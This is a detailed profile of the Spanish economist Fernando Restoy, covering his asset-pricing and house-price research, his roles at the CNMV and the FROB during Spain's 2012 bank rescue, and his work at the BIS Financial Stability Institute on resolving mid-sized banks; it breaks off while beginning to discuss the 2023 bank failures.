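# Fernando Restoy: career and main publications, from the Banco de España to the BIS Financial Stability Institute

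## Education, economic research and the securities regulator, 1984 to 2012

Fernando Restoy Lozano, born in Madrid in 1961, is a Spanish economist. He has been a central bank researcher, a securities regulator, a bank supervisor and the head of a public fund for failing banks. Since 1 January 2017 he has chaired the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel. His main posts run as follows, going by his official profile, BIS's *Fernando Restoy*, and by BIS's *Fernando Restoy appointed as Chair of the Financial Stability Institute* (2016):

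| Years | Post | The institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2007 | Research posts, Banco de España | Spain's central bank also supervises Spanish banks, since November 2014 together with the European Central Bank. |
| 1995–1997 | Economic Advisor and Head of the Monetary Framework Section, European Monetary Institute | This Frankfurt body prepared the single currency and was the forerunner of the European Central Bank. |
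| 2007–2012 | Board member, then vice-chair, CNMV | The Comisión Nacional del Mercado de Valores regulates Spain's securities markets. |
| 2012–2016 | Deputy governor, Banco de España | The deputy governor ranks second in the central bank. |
| 2012–2015 | Chair, FROB | The Fondo de Reestructuración Ordenada Bancaria recapitalises, restructures or winds up failing Spanish banks with public money. |
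| 2014–2016 | Member of the Supervisory Board, Single Supervisory Mechanism | Through this system the European Central Bank and national authorities supervise euro area banks. |
| Since 2017 | Chair, FSI | The FSI, a part of the BIS, helps financial supervisors worldwide to understand and apply international standards; central banks own the BIS, which serves them. |

### Education and the Banco de España

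Restoy graduated in economics from the Complutense University of Madrid in 1984 with the premio extraordinario, a prize for outstanding graduates. He then earned a master's in econometrics and mathematical economics from the London School of Economics (1988) and a doctorate from Harvard (1991). His thesis, *Essays in Intertemporal Asset Pricing*, belongs to the branch of finance concerned with what people will pay today for uncertain future payoffs. He joined the Banco de España in 1991, and during the 1990s he also taught at the Complutense and at Charles III University of Madrid.

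Four of his papers appeared in the bank's working paper series in 1994 and 1995. With Juan Ayuso and María Pérez Jurado, he studied whether exchange rate risk had risen after European governments widened the bands within which their currencies could move against each other. He and Ana Revenga examined how flexible an exchange rate should be in an economy with rigidities between sectors and goods that are not traded internationally. With Francisco Alonso, he studied how much investors in Spanish shares earned for bearing volatility. He wrote the most ambitious of the four, *Approximate Equilibrium Asset Prices* (1995), with Philippe Weil of the Université Libre de Bruxelles.

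By then he was moving to Frankfurt, where he spent two years at the European Monetary Institute while it prepared a common monetary policy for countries that still had their own currencies. He then returned to the research side of the Banco de España, where he became head of a department in 2001. José Luis Malo de Molina ran the bank's research as a whole, leading the Directorate General of Economics, Statistics and Research for more than two decades until he resigned in 2015, according to Banco de España's *Research Update* (2015).

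### Pricing assets from consumption

When Restoy was a student, finance had two standard explanations for why one asset pays more, on average, than another. Both were versions of the capital asset pricing model (CAPM). In the market version, investors demand extra return from an asset that does badly when their total wealth does badly. In the consumption version, they demand it from an asset that does badly when they have to cut their spending. Around 1990 several economists, including Weil, worked out a more general description of people's preferences, under which the extra return looked like a blend of the two.

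Restoy and Weil thought this reading misleading. What people spend depends on what their wealth earns, so the two risks cannot be separate. The link between them is the consumption function, the rule by which people decide how much of their wealth to spend. Economists had understandably neglected it, because they can rarely solve for it exactly under uncertainty.

They also objected that most researchers tested the market version with stock market returns, although the test requires the return on all wealth. In the United States in 1969, business wealth of every kind made up only 21% of total domestic wealth, and all wealth other than human capital made up 47%. Human capital, meaning people's skills and earning power, has no price quoted on any exchange.

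The derivation begins with a budget constraint: tomorrow's wealth is whatever people have not consumed today, multiplied by the return on it. In logarithms the constraint is awkward, because the ratio of consumption to wealth enters through a curve. Restoy and Weil replace the curve with its tangent at the average value of that (log) ratio, a device they took from the economist John Campbell. This is the approximation in the title, and it yields a simple piece of accounting:

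*surprise in the return on wealth = surprise in consumption growth − surprise in the consumption-to-wealth ratio*

If wealth has earned more than people expected, they either spend more or spend a smaller share of what they have.

The next step removes the ratio, which nobody observes either. Let ρ stand for how strongly people dislike uneven consumption over time. As long as the uncertainty about consumption stays constant, a consumer who plans ahead sets the ratio according to one thing only, the consumption growth expected in future. Substituting that into the accounting relation gives the return on wealth from consumption alone:

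*return on wealth = a constant + ρ × consumption growth + (1 − ρ) × the revision in discounted consumption growth, from this period onwards*

An economist with a consumption series and a statistical model to forecast it can therefore reconstruct the return on wealth, which can't be observed in any market. When ρ equals one, the revision drops out and the return on wealth moves one for one with consumption growth.

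The same substitution prices any single asset. Write γ for aversion to risk, *C* for the covariance of the asset's return with consumption in the next period, and *F* for its covariance with news about consumption further off. Leaving aside a small term in the asset's own variance, the return over and above the safe rate is:

*excess return = γC + γF − ρF*

The first term is the familiar one. People want compensation for holding an asset that pays off when they are already comfortable, because it is a poor hedge. The second term reflects precautionary saving, since the asset delivers wealth just as good news about the future makes savings less necessary. The third term lowers the premium, because such an asset also evens out consumption between dates, and people who value that will accept a lower return. In the preferences that most textbooks use, γ and ρ are equal, so the last two terms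 cancel and leave the ordinary consumption CAPM. If ρ is well above γ and consumption growth is persistent, the third term can even make the premium negative for an asset that moves with consumption.

Much of the rest of the paper examines when the formula still holds. It holds in almost the same form when the volatility of consumption changes over time, provided the volatility follows a statistical process called GARCH, whose properties Restoy had worked out in his thesis. Premiums then vary over time too. On real interest rates, the paper also shows that people who are indifferent to an immediate gamble may still demand a premium on long bonds, because they care about when they consume.

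The model assumes identical, infinitely long-lived consumers who can trade every form of wealth, including their own future earnings. It takes consumption as given and explains only prices. The method avoids the need to measure wealth but depends on consumption data instead. Campbell had done the opposite, eliminating consumption from the formulas because he considered national consumption figures a poor guide to what people who hold assets consume. Restoy and Weil concede that either model can be rewritten as the other. They chose theirs because they judged wealth to be at least as hard to measure as consumption, and their own figures for the United States make that judgement look reasonable.

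The *Review of Finance* published *Approximate Equilibrium Asset Prices* (Restoy and Weil, 2011) sixteen years after the first version, which had the same title. The published version added a comparison between the reconstructed return on wealth and actual stock market returns. Lars Peter Hansen cited the paper in his 2013 Nobel lecture.

### House prices and rents

Restoy and Juan Ayuso, a colleague at the Banco de España, applied this approach to housing. A house, like a share, gives its owner a stream of income, either as rent from a tenant or as the rent saved by living there. Its price should equal the present value of that stream.

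As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a flat earns 9,000 euros in rent in the first year and the rent grows by 2% a year for ever. At a discount rate of 6%, the flat is worth 9,000 / (0.06 − 0.02), or 225,000 euros. At 5%, it is worth 9,000 / (0.05 − 0.02), or 300,000 euros. If similar flats sell for 270,000 euros, an analyst who discounts at 6% will call the market 20% overvalued, and one who discounts at 5% will call it 10% undervalued, even though they agree on all the facts about the flat.

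This mattered in Spain around 2003 because interest rates had fallen a long way as the country prepared to join the euro, and the average appraised price of a home had risen by 78% between 1997 and 2002. Ayuso, Blanco and Restoy acknowledged in *House prices and real interest rates in Spain* that, on simple asset-pricing relations, lower real interest rates could account for the whole rise, before they turned to more refined models. Anyone arguing that Spanish housing was overvalued therefore first had to specify and justify a discount rate.

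Ayuso and Restoy's *House prices and rents* (2003) lets the discount rate vary with consumption. Households in the model choose how much to consume and how much housing to occupy. If they expect to consume more later, they need a higher return to put off spending, so they discount future rents more heavily. How much more depends on their willingness to shift consumption between dates, which ρ also represents in Restoy's work with Weil.

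Nobody can observe the combined basket of goods and housing that households consume, or what households expect. *House prices in Spain*, a plainer account by Ayuso, Martínez and colleagues (2003) in the bank's *Economic Bulletin*, explains how the two economists dealt with this. They rearranged the pricing equation until it contained only prices and quantities with published figures. In place of expectations, they used forecasts from a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts several series from their own and each other's past values. They also estimated a second path, along which prices usually return gradually to equilibrium. Homes take time to build, so some overshooting after a jump in demand is normal.

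Ayuso and Restoy applied this method to data from 1987 to 2002 for Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found that by 2002 the ratio of house prices to rents was about 20% above its equilibrium in Spain and the United Kingdom, and about 7% above in the United States. Part of the earlier rise in Spain was a recovery from the first half of the 1990s, when homes were undervalued after the boom of the late 1980s ended. Another method used at the bank, which related prices to household income and interest rates, gave an overvaluation of 8% to 17% for Spain. The Banco de España (2004) cited the estimate of "around 20%" in a public address and warned of its wide margin of uncertainty.

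House prices kept rising, and three years later Ayuso and Restoy (2006) checked whether their result depended on their choice of model. *El precio de la vivienda en España* used quarterly Spanish data from 1987 to the end of 2004 and tried four other discount rates. Three followed the return on a portfolio: the IBEX 35 index of large Spanish shares, an index of government debt, and the mix of financial assets that households held. The fourth was constant. Only the constant rate was inconsistent with the data, which casts doubt on the common practice of comparing the current price-to-rent ratio with its historical average. Estimates using the other three rates and the original model put the ratio between 24% and 32% above equilibrium. Including taxes barely changed the average. Other forecasters' estimates varied much more widely, from 13% at the OECD to more than 50% at *The Economist*.

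In the 2006 article, Ayuso and Restoy use "bubble" only for prices that rise because people expect them to rise, and "overvaluation" for the ordinary overshoot of a slow market. To distinguish the two, they compared the observed ratio with the second path and found it only about 2% too high. They concluded that Spain had an overvaluation and no bubble, and that a gradual correction was the most likely outcome. However, they cautioned that if unusually fast price growth went on for long enough, it could become part of people's expectations and encourage speculation.

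Spanish house prices began to fall in 2008 and went on falling for roughly six years, and loans to property developers helped to bring down a good part of the savings bank sector. The finding of overvaluation has held up well. It was unwelcome when the bank published it, and it came years before the fall. The expectation of an orderly correction has not held up, and the weak point was probably the 2% figure. Ayuso and Restoy estimated the normal path of adjustment from a sample that contained just one earlier boom, the one of the late 1980s. A small gap therefore meant that this boom was unfolding much as the last one had, which is rather less comforting than it sounds. The method also had no place for the banks that were lending the money. (It could have erred in the other direction too. A high price-to-rent ratio may mean that rents are too low, so the authors treated their estimate as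 an upper limit for the overvaluation of the homes themselves.)

### The securities regulator

Restoy left research in July 2007 to join the board of the CNMV. He was its vice-chair from October 2008 to June 2012, under the chair, Julio Segura.

The CNMV approves the prospectus that a company must publish before offering securities to the public, checks the accounts of listed companies, supervises investment firms and funds, and brings disciplinary cases. The board takes the important decisions collectively, so Restoy had a vote and a senior voice but could not decide a case alone. The CNMV answers to parliament through a yearly report. Segura presented one to the economy committee of the lower house, the Congreso de los Diputados (2012), on 29 May, shortly before Restoy left.

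From 1 January 2008 he chaired CESR-Fin, the financial reporting group of the Committee of European Securities Regulators, one of two international posts that came with the job. Listed companies in the European Union had been using common international accounting standards for only a few years, and the group's task was to get national regulators to enforce them in the same way. It could agree on a shared reading of a rule or give advice, but it could not overrule a national authority or rewrite a standard. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which has stronger powers, replaced the committee in 2011.

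Restoy was also vice-chair of the Technical Committee of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators. The committee, since succeeded by IOSCO's Board, drafted international standards for securities markets. The standards have no legal force until a country writes them into its own rules.

Segura Sánchez (2023), in *La crisis y la protección de los inversores no profesionales*, names the two episodes that Spaniards most often describe as harmful to small savers: the preference shares that banks sold to ordinary customers, and the stock market listing of Bankia. Bankia, a merger of seven savings banks, sold its shares to the public in July 2011, while Restoy was vice-chair of the CNMV, and needed a state rescue less than a year later. A regulator that approves a prospectus confirms that it is complete, consistent and comprehensible, but does not vouch for the shares. Bankia's solvency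 was a matter for the Banco de España. La Marea's *El juez Andreu propone juzgar a la antigua cúpula de Bankia* (2017) reported that an investigating judge had sent Bankia's former managers to trial in May 2017 and cleared both the CNMV and the Banco de España. The Audiencia Nacional's *Sentencia 13/2020* (2020) acquitted all 34 defendants of defrauding investors and falsifying accounts. The court noted that every supervisor had approved the listing, and judged the information in the prospectus broad and accurate.

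## Deputy governor and chair of the bank-resolution fund, 2012 to 2016

Restoy returned to the Banco de España as deputy governor on 18 June 2012, a few days after Luis María Linde became governor. A week later the Spanish government asked its European partners for money to repair its banks.

The worst losses were in the savings banks, on their loans to property developers. During the boom, this lending had grown faster than deposits, so the savings banks had borrowed the difference from other banks and on international markets, and that funding dried up in the crisis. The FROB had already tried twice to repair the damage. Its later chair, Ponce Huerta (2019), reports in *El FROB en la reestructuración del sistema bancario español* that it first bought about €9.7 billion in preference shares from merging savings banks, and then about €5.7 billion in ordinary shares from four banks that needed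 more capital. Doubts about the banks remained because preference shares were expensive for weak banks and did not count as capital of the best quality, and because the economy shrank again in 2012.

### The European loan and who took the decisions

Investors also doubted the Spanish state's own debt. In November, Restoy (2012) explained in *Reform of the Spanish banking sector* that a purely Spanish rescue would therefore have tied weak banks more closely to a weak borrower. The euro area's finance ministers had approved a loan of up to €100 billion on 20 July 2012. Spain drew €41.27 billion: €39.08 billion for eight banks and €2.19 billion for a stake in Sareb, a new company for taking over bad property assets. The state borrowed the money from the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, and lent it to the FROB, so the risk stayed with Spanish taxpayers.

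In return, Spain agreed to have an outside consultant test its banks and to move the property assets of aided banks into Sareb. Banks that took aid had to shrink, and their shareholders and junior creditors had to bear losses first. Other conditions covered the regulation and supervision of the whole sector. The programme ended in January 2014.

As chair of the FROB, Restoy could not approve a bank's plan on his own. By law the deputy governor chaired the fund's governing board, but from August 2012 the Banco de España chose only four of its nine members. The other five were senior officials from the economy and finance ministries, who could outvote the central bank. A plan also needed approval from the Banco de España's executive commission, where Restoy had another vote, and from the European Commission, which polices state aid.

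### Measuring the shortfall and sorting the banks

A rough exercise in June 2012 had estimated that the sector needed €51 billion to €62 billion in capital. From July to September the consultancy Oliver Wyman repeated it bank by bank, using data on individual loans. The four big audit firms checked the data, and six valuation companies checked the property.

The test measured how much capital each bank would need for its core capital to stay at 6% of its risk-weighted assets if the economy shrank by 6.5% over three years. It assumed a loss of 64% on repossessed property. Restoy defended these assumptions as very conservative, and Funcas, a Spanish research foundation, noted that they were harsher than those the International Monetary Fund had used. The shortfall came to €59 billion.

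The results decided how the authorities treated each bank:

| Position after the test | Banks |
|---|---|
| No shortfall | Seven groups with 62% of the loans examined |
| Shortfall the bank could cover itself | Banco Popular, Ibercaja |
| Shortfall requiring state aid | Liberbank, Banco Mare Nostrum (BMN), Caja3, Banco CEISS |
| FROB already in control | BFA-Bankia, Catalunya Banc, NCG Banco, Banco de Valencia |

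The four banks under FROB control accounted for 86% of the shortfall. The state injected much less than €59 billion because banks could first reduce the amount they needed by selling businesses, transferring assets to Sareb, raising private capital or imposing losses on junior creditors.

### Catalunya Banc, step by step

Catalunya Banc came out of a merger of three Catalan savings banks, and the FROB had put almost €3 billion into it by the end of 2011. In September 2013, Restoy told a subcommittee of Congress that the bank's plan had estimated its remaining need at €9,084 million, after the relief it would get from Sareb and its junior creditors, and that the FROB's board had injected that sum on 26 December 2012 (FROB, 2013).

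Five days later the bank transferred its property assets to Sareb in exchange for state-guaranteed bonds. Sareb paid the assets' estimated economic value, less a further reduction for buying in bulk, running costs and the years it would need to sell them. Across the sector, the average discount from gross book value was 45.6% on loans and 63% on repossessed property. Sareb took on about 200,000 assets in all, for €50.7 billion.

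Junior creditors took losses next, in June 2013. They held preference shares, which have no repayment date and pay a return only under certain conditions, and subordinated debt, which ranks behind ordinary debt if a bank fails. At Catalunya Banc these securities had a face value of €1,818 million. The bank bought them back at an average discount of 25% and required most holders to reinvest the proceeds in its shares. Holders of debt with a fixed repayment date could choose ordinary debt instead, at a larger discount. The exchange added about €1,676 million to the bank's capital before tax.

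The new shares were not listed on any exchange, so holders had nowhere to sell them. The deposit guarantee fund, which the banks finance, offered to buy them from retail customers at a further discount of 13.8%. Someone with €10,000 of preference shares and an average loss would have received €7,500 in new shares, which they could sell to the fund for about €6,465. Holders of 97% of the eligible shares accepted, which cost the fund just over €1 billion. Customers who could show that the bank had mis-sold them the product could go to arbitration. By September 2013 an independent expert had admitted the claims of 28,474 customers, or 36% of the total.

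The FROB then prepared the sale, and its advisers recommended separately selling a portfolio of mortgages with a gross value of about €6.4 billion and little commercial appeal, because the investors who wanted to manage bad loans were different from the banks looking for branches and customers. The investment firm Blackstone won the portfolio on 17 July 2014, with support from the FROB that Restoy estimated at €649 million. Four days later, the FROB's board awarded the bank itself to Banco Bilbao Vizcaya Argentaria (BBVA), which had offered €1,187 million (FROB, 2014). The European Commission approved the revised plan that December, according to the official gazette (BOE, 2015).

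Restoy told the Congreso de los Diputados in April 2015 that the final price was €1,165 million, shared between the FROB and the deposit guarantee fund. After accounting for the guarantees to both buyers and the support for the mortgage sale, he valued the whole operation at €328 million for the FROB. Ponce Huerta puts the FROB's receipts before guarantees at €782 million. On either figure, the public recovered very little of the €12,052 million it had put in.

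### Bankia and the banks the state kept

Bankia was the largest rescue. The FROB put €17,959 million into Bankia and its parent company, BFA, under the European programme, on top of €4,465 million from 2010. In April 2013 it cut the nominal value of each Bankia share from two euros to one cent, which left the small investors who had bought in the 2011 listing with almost nothing.

The FROB had to sell or liquidate Catalunya Banc and NCG Banco within five years. It had no such obligation with Bankia and BMN, so Restoy could argue for patience. Bankia earned €771 million in 2014 and was about to pay its first dividend since the rescue, but he told Congress in April 2015 that the market had weakened since the FROB's last sale of shares and that it might be prudent to wait before selling more.

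The state has kept its stake much longer than he probably expected. Bankia absorbed BMN and then merged into CaixaBank in 2021. In July 2026 the FROB still held about 18% of CaixaBank through BFA and had until December 2027 to sell, according to evidence before the Congreso de los Diputados.

Whether the state gained by keeping its stake depends on the starting date. In April 2015 Restoy valued BFA's 62% of Bankia at €9,272 million, using the previous day's share price. The FROB valued BFA at €8,692 million at the end of 2024. BFA had sold some shares and collected dividends in between, so the state did not lose by waiting to sell, but most of the sharp rise in the value of the CaixaBank stake since 2020 only made up for an earlier fall.

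### The cost to the public

All three estimates below cover aid that went through the FROB. They differ mainly in what they count as money recovered.

| Date and source | Aid granted | Recovered | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015, Restoy before the Congreso de los Diputados | €56,181 million | €1,884 million | Capital and guarantees; he expected another €3,092 million soon and left out the unsold stakes in Bankia and BMN |
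| 2019, Ponce Huerta | €56,545 million | €5,911 million | Capital only; recoveries include €1,434 million of interest |
| September 2025, the FROB's chair before the Congreso de los Diputados | €58,600 million | €6,922 million | Recoveries include €1,445 million of interest and €1,000 million of dividends from BFA |

According to the 2025 figures, the FROB had recovered about 12% of the aid, or less than 8% excluding interest and dividends. The remaining CaixaBank stake will increase the amount recovered, but the total will still fall far short of the aid given.

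The table also leaves out some large items. Ponce Huerta estimates that the deposit guarantee fund contributed another €20.2 billion, which the banks paid. At the 2025 hearing, a deputy cited a figure from Spain's Court of Auditors of €71.8 billion in public resources. Sareb's debt, which the state guarantees, is a further burden.

Restoy was badly wrong about Sareb. In a November 2012 speech he expected it to earn "an attractive return on equity in normal circumstances", though he warned that the first few years might be modest. Sareb lost €585 million in 2014. Private investors originally held most of its shares, but the FROB has had the majority since 2022, when the authorities recognised Sareb's debt as public debt. It is due to enter liquidation in November 2027. In 2025 a deputy from the left-wing group Sumar told Congress that the FROB's chair at the time of Sareb's creation had forecast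 a return of 15% even in a conservative scenario. Restoy's 2012 speech contains no percentage.

### Small investors, sale prices and the courts

About 70% of the buyers of the preference shares were retail customers, and many had thought they were making something like a deposit. Ponce Huerta acknowledges serious failures of transparency in how banks sold the shares. In 2015 Álvaro Anchuelo, a deputy for the centrist party UPyD, called the customers' compensation partial and insufficient, and asked why foreign creditors of the savings banks had got all their money back.

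Restoy answered that losses for junior creditors were a condition of European aid, and that the public money had been spent to protect depositors and had not rescued any shareholder. On mis-selling, he pointed to the arbitration, in which independent experts had accepted claims from about 300,000 customers of the nationalised banks, who would recover the full face value of their investment. They made up 72% of those who had applied and 57% of those eligible to apply. That is a substantial remedy, although the number of accepted claims also shows how widespread the mis-selling had been. The government also helped design the arbitration through a decree-law of March 2013, BOE (2013), which created a commission to study the complaints and set basic criteria for banks in which the FROB held a stake.

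Other deputies thought the FROB had sold too early and too cheaply. Juan Moscoso del Prado, for the Socialists, cited NCG Banco, which the Venezuelan-owned Banesco had bought for €1,003 million, or 36% of its book value. He said the bank had made more than its purchase price in its first year under the new owner, counting €601 million in deferred tax assets.

Restoy replied that much of this profit would not recur, because it came from tax assets, asset sales and the release of old provisions, and that the restrictions that came with FROB ownership would have kept the bank from competing as freely. He argued that an open auction was the best way to find a fair price, and NCG had attracted six binding offers. This is a good defence of the price at the time, but it is less convincing on why the FROB sold when it did. The FROB awarded Catalunya Banc with more than three years left of its five-year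 limit, and Restoy conceded that people could reasonably disagree about whether waiting would have brought in more.

Joan Coscubiela, a left-wing deputy from Catalonia, wanted the state to keep a public bank and objected that selling to BBVA made the sector more concentrated. Restoy answered that the European rules required a purely competitive sale and did not allow for such aims.

The FROB's conduct in the Bankia case also drew criticism. It had joined the criminal proceedings over the 2011 listing as an injured party, yet it challenged the court experts who had found fault with Bankia's accounts and appealed against the bail the judge had set. Anchuelo accused Restoy of confusing the public interest with the Treasury's interests, and said most of the other accusing parties wanted the FROB out of the case.

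Restoy said that the law gave the FROB two duties, to help establish the facts and to protect public assets. The state owned most of Bankia and would bear much of any penalty. He called the experts competent and independent, but thought they had not supported some of their central conclusions well enough, since bank accounts depend heavily on estimates of future losses. The Audiencia Nacional's acquittals in 2020 are more consistent with his doubts than with Anchuelo's criticism. The FROB's position was still awkward, because it was an injured party with a financial interest in the defence.

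Elsewhere the FROB pursued former managers more conventionally. By April 2015 it had commissioned 90 forensic reviews and was a party to 20 criminal cases. Ten years later, final judgments had awarded it €303 million.

### One official, two institutions

Until 2015 Restoy was a senior official of both the bank supervisor and the resolution fund. A supervisor may hesitate to declare a bank failure that reflects badly on its own work, and when the same person is responsible for both supervision and resolution, there is no outsider to push for that declaration.

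The two institutions worked closely together, as they did when Banco de Madrid collapsed in March 2015. The US Treasury had named the bank's Andorran parent as a money-laundering concern, and customers withdrew €124 million, more than a fifth of deposits, in three days. The Banco de España's executive commission advised the FROB on 18 March that no public interest justified a resolution. Two days later the FROB told the court that it agreed, and the bank went into ordinary insolvency proceedings.

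Anchuelo asked whether the Banco de España had bypassed the FROB, since it was the judge who had asked for the FROB's opinion. Restoy defended the outcome on its merits. The bank held 0.04% of the sector's assets and performed no critical function, and keeping it open would have required public loans. Depositors with up to €100,000 were covered. The reasoning is persuasive, but the case could not test whether the FROB would ever have contradicted the supervisor. (Ponce Huerta notes that the insolvency was still unfinished almost four years later. The lack of a good procedure for small and medium-sized banks became one of Restoy's main subjects in Basel.)

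Parliament changed the arrangement with Law 11/2015 of 18 June, which brought European resolution rules into Spanish law. Its preamble cites the conflict of interest between supervision and resolution as a reason to separate them. The law gave the FROB a full-time chair, appointed by the government for a single five-year term after a hearing in Congress. As deputy governor, Restoy could therefore no longer hold the post. Jaime Ponce, who had become the FROB's director earlier in 2015, took over that summer. Restoy stayed on the board as vice-chair, a position the law assigned to the deputy governor.

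The separation was incomplete because the Banco de España kept responsibility for planning for bank failures. Restoy had supported this in April, pointing out that most European countries placed their resolution authority in an autonomous unit inside the supervisor. He considered the Spanish division unusual but a "reasonable balance" between the FROB's experience and the need for coordination. Moscoso accepted the bill but worried that the FROB would still own banks that might one day need resolution.

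### The European supervisory board and his resignation

From 2014 Restoy also represented the Banco de España on the Supervisory Board of the Single Supervisory Mechanism. The board prepares decisions on the euro area's largest banks, such as setting capital requirements and approving new managers. These decisions are adopted unless the European Central Bank's Governing Council objects. Members must act in the interest of the European Union as a whole. The board meets in private, so there is no public record of how Restoy argued or voted.

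The health check of European banks that preceded the new system showed in October 2014 that Spanish banks needed the smallest corrections to the value of their assets. Of those under restructuring or resolution plans, only Liberbank had a capital shortfall, a tiny one that it had already covered. Restoy told Congress that these results were objective evidence that the strategy had met its main goals. They are fair evidence that the banks were sound again by the end of 2013. But the check came after the state had injected €39 billion, and it could not show whether the same repair might have cost less.

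In 2016 the Banco de España published Restoy (2016), *Los retos del marco de resolución europeo*, another of his texts on the European rules for failing banks. On 23 December the cabinet took note of his resignation as deputy governor, effective 1 January 2017, about a year and a half before his six-year term would have ended. BOE's *Real Decreto 720/2016, de 23 de diciembre* (2016) thanks him for his services and gives no reason, but he became chair of the FSI on the day the resignation took effect.

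## Chair of the Financial Stability Institute and his work on failing banks, from 2017

The BIS announced Restoy's appointment on 29 July 2016, five months before he left Madrid. He succeeded Josef Tošovský, chair since 2000, for a five-year term. As a senior official, he also takes part in the general management of the BIS.

The BIS and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international capital rules for banks, founded the FSI in 1999, according to WatersTechnology's *Financial Stability Institute Names New Chair*. The FSI runs seminars and online courses on the standards that other bodies write, brings supervisors together to discuss them, and publishes papers on how countries apply them. The papers give their authors' views and do not commit the BIS or its members. The FSI has no power over any bank or supervisor and sets no binding standards, so Restoy, who had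 voted on bank rescues for four years, could now influence policy only by persuasion.

Under Restoy, the FSI published about nine papers a year in *FSI Insights*, a series on how authorities put policy into practice, between number 10 in October 2018 and number 45 in July 2022. A separate series, *FSI Briefs*, had reached number 20 by September 2023. The BIS lists 21 publications and 53 speeches under Restoy's own name. Two of his regular co-authors are lawyers who came from authorities that handle failing banks. Ruth Walters joined from the Bank of England in 2018, and Rastko Vrbaski joined from FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, in 2019. Walters also helps to organise exercises in which authorities rehearse the failure of a bank that operates in several countries.

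In 2021 Unidroit, an intergovernmental body that works to harmonise private law, invited the FSI to help write a guide for legislators on liquidating banks. Unidroit adopted the guide in 2025, and the FSI now uses it in its courses.

Restoy's first term ran until the end of 2021, and he has remained in the post. He was still chair on 1 September 2026, when he delivered *The quest for a more efficient bank resolution regime* (Restoy, 2026), a speech for Unidroit's centenary in Paris. His BIS profile does not list an end date for his current term or a successor. He also sits on the advisory council of the Florence School of Banking and Finance.

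### The gap for mid-sized banks

Much of Restoy's work in Basel concerns the choice between resolving a failing bank in the public interest and putting it through ordinary insolvency, which is the choice the Spanish authorities had faced with Banco de Madrid. Resolution follows common European rules, while insolvency law differs from country to country. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, makes this choice for the largest banks in the euro area.

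Restoy, Vrbaski and Walters (2020) reviewed the early record of this system in *Bank failure management in the European banking union*. Of the 19 failures they listed, the SRB had sent only Banco Popular to resolution. The bank, which had been left to cover its own shortfall after the 2012 stress test, failed in June 2017 with €148 billion in assets. That month, the SRB decided that two banks in the Veneto, with €34 billion and €28 billion in assets, did not need resolution because other banks in the region could take over their functions. The Italian government still supported their liquidation with public money, arguing that a sudden stop would destroy value and cut off lending to families and firms.

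This follows from the rules on how resolutions are funded. European banks must meet a minimum requirement, known as MREL, for capital and other liabilities that can absorb losses. In a resolution, the authority writes these off or converts them into shares (bail-in). The Single Resolution Fund, which the banks finance, can help only after shareholders and creditors have absorbed losses equal to 8% of the bank's total liabilities and own funds, and it can contribute no more than 5% of that total.

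A large bank can reach the 8% by writing off bonds sold to professional investors. A mid-sized bank that lives on deposits has few such bonds, so its large depositors might have to take losses instead. About 60% of the significant banks under European supervision had never issued convertible instruments, and a quarter had not issued subordinated debt either. Restoy and his co-authors only partly supported having supervisors require these banks to issue more of these instruments, because they feared that a bank with no experience of the bond market would look for riskier investments to cover the cost.

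### Using deposit insurance to sell a bank

They preferred to sell the failed bank's business, deposits included, to a healthy bank over a weekend. Depositors keep access to their money and the failed bank leaves the market. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in the United States had handled almost 500 failures since 2007, most of them in this way and usually with support from its insurance fund. Restoy himself had sold Catalunya Banc to BBVA, but only after the state had put in €12 billion.

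In Europe, the obstacle was a cap on what the national deposit insurer could contribute. It could pay no more than it would have lost by compensating insured depositors and then claiming the money back in the liquidation. European law put insured deposits first in the queue of creditors, and an insurer that compensated depositors took their place in that queue. It could therefore expect to recover nearly everything, so its cap was often close to zero.

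In an illustrative case, a bank with a balance sheet of 100 owes 60 to insured depositors and 34 to depositors above the insurance limit of €100,000, and the other 6 is capital and bonds. Bad loans then come to light and the bank fails. A buyer would pay 88 for the assets as a going business, while a liquidator would raise only 70 by selling them piecemeal. Once the capital and bonds are wiped out, deposits of 94 remain against assets of 88, so a buyer who takes on all the deposits needs another 6. The resolution fund cannot provide it, because the rule requires investors to absorb losses of 8 first and they have absorbed only 6.

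| | Insured deposits rank first | All deposits rank equally |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's payment to insured depositors in a liquidation | 60 | 60 |
| Insurer's share of the 70 raised | 60 | 44.7 |
| Insurer's net loss, and so the cap on its contribution | 0 | 15.3 |
| Amount the buyer needs | 6 | 6 |
| Outcome | No sale | Sale |

The 2020 paper proposed moving from the first column to the second. It argued that there was little reason to rank insured deposits first, since the insurance already protects those depositors. The priority benefits the insurer and the banks that finance it, but leaves large depositors worse off and gives them more reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

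The same reasoning works for any bank. Let *C* stand for insured deposits, *D* for all deposits, *A* for what a buyer would pay for the assets and *L* for what a liquidator would raise. When all deposits rank equally, the insurer can fund the sale if:

*D − A ≤ C × (1 − L/D)*

The left side is the amount the buyer needs. The right side is the loss per euro of deposits in a liquidation, multiplied by the insured deposits. If only 20 of the 94 in the illustration were insured, the right side would fall to about 5 and the sale would fail. Restoy and his co-authors therefore concluded that banks with many large deposits would still need a fair amount of loss-absorbing debt. The authorities could ask for less from other banks, because a sale would have become a more reliable plan.

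The insurer never pays more than it would in a liquidation, but this cap rises only because the new ranking makes liquidation more expensive for the insurer and correspondingly cheaper for large depositors. The sale costs the insurer 6 in either column. The banks that finance the insurer would thus pay 6 under the new ranking, where they would have paid nothing under the old one. The case for the change has to rest on the total cost to the insurer and the depositors, which is 24 in a liquidation and 6 in a sale.

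The authors also wanted to bring national insolvency rules closer together and to put stricter conditions on public money in liquidations, so that governments would have less reason to avoid resolution. They called all this a "basic reform" and admitted that its main defect was that banks would remain tied to the finances of their home country, because the SRB would decide on a sale and a national fund would pay for it. They therefore proposed adding a European deposit insurance scheme in a second stage. The SRB would manage the scheme and decide how to handle every failing bank in the banking union, the EU's shared system for supervising and resolving banks.

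### What he concluded from the failures of 2023

In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in the United States, and the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse. None of the three cases followed the normal procedure. The American authorities used an exception for systemic risk to protect all deposits, and the Swiss gave public guarantees without formally declaring Credit Suisse failing.

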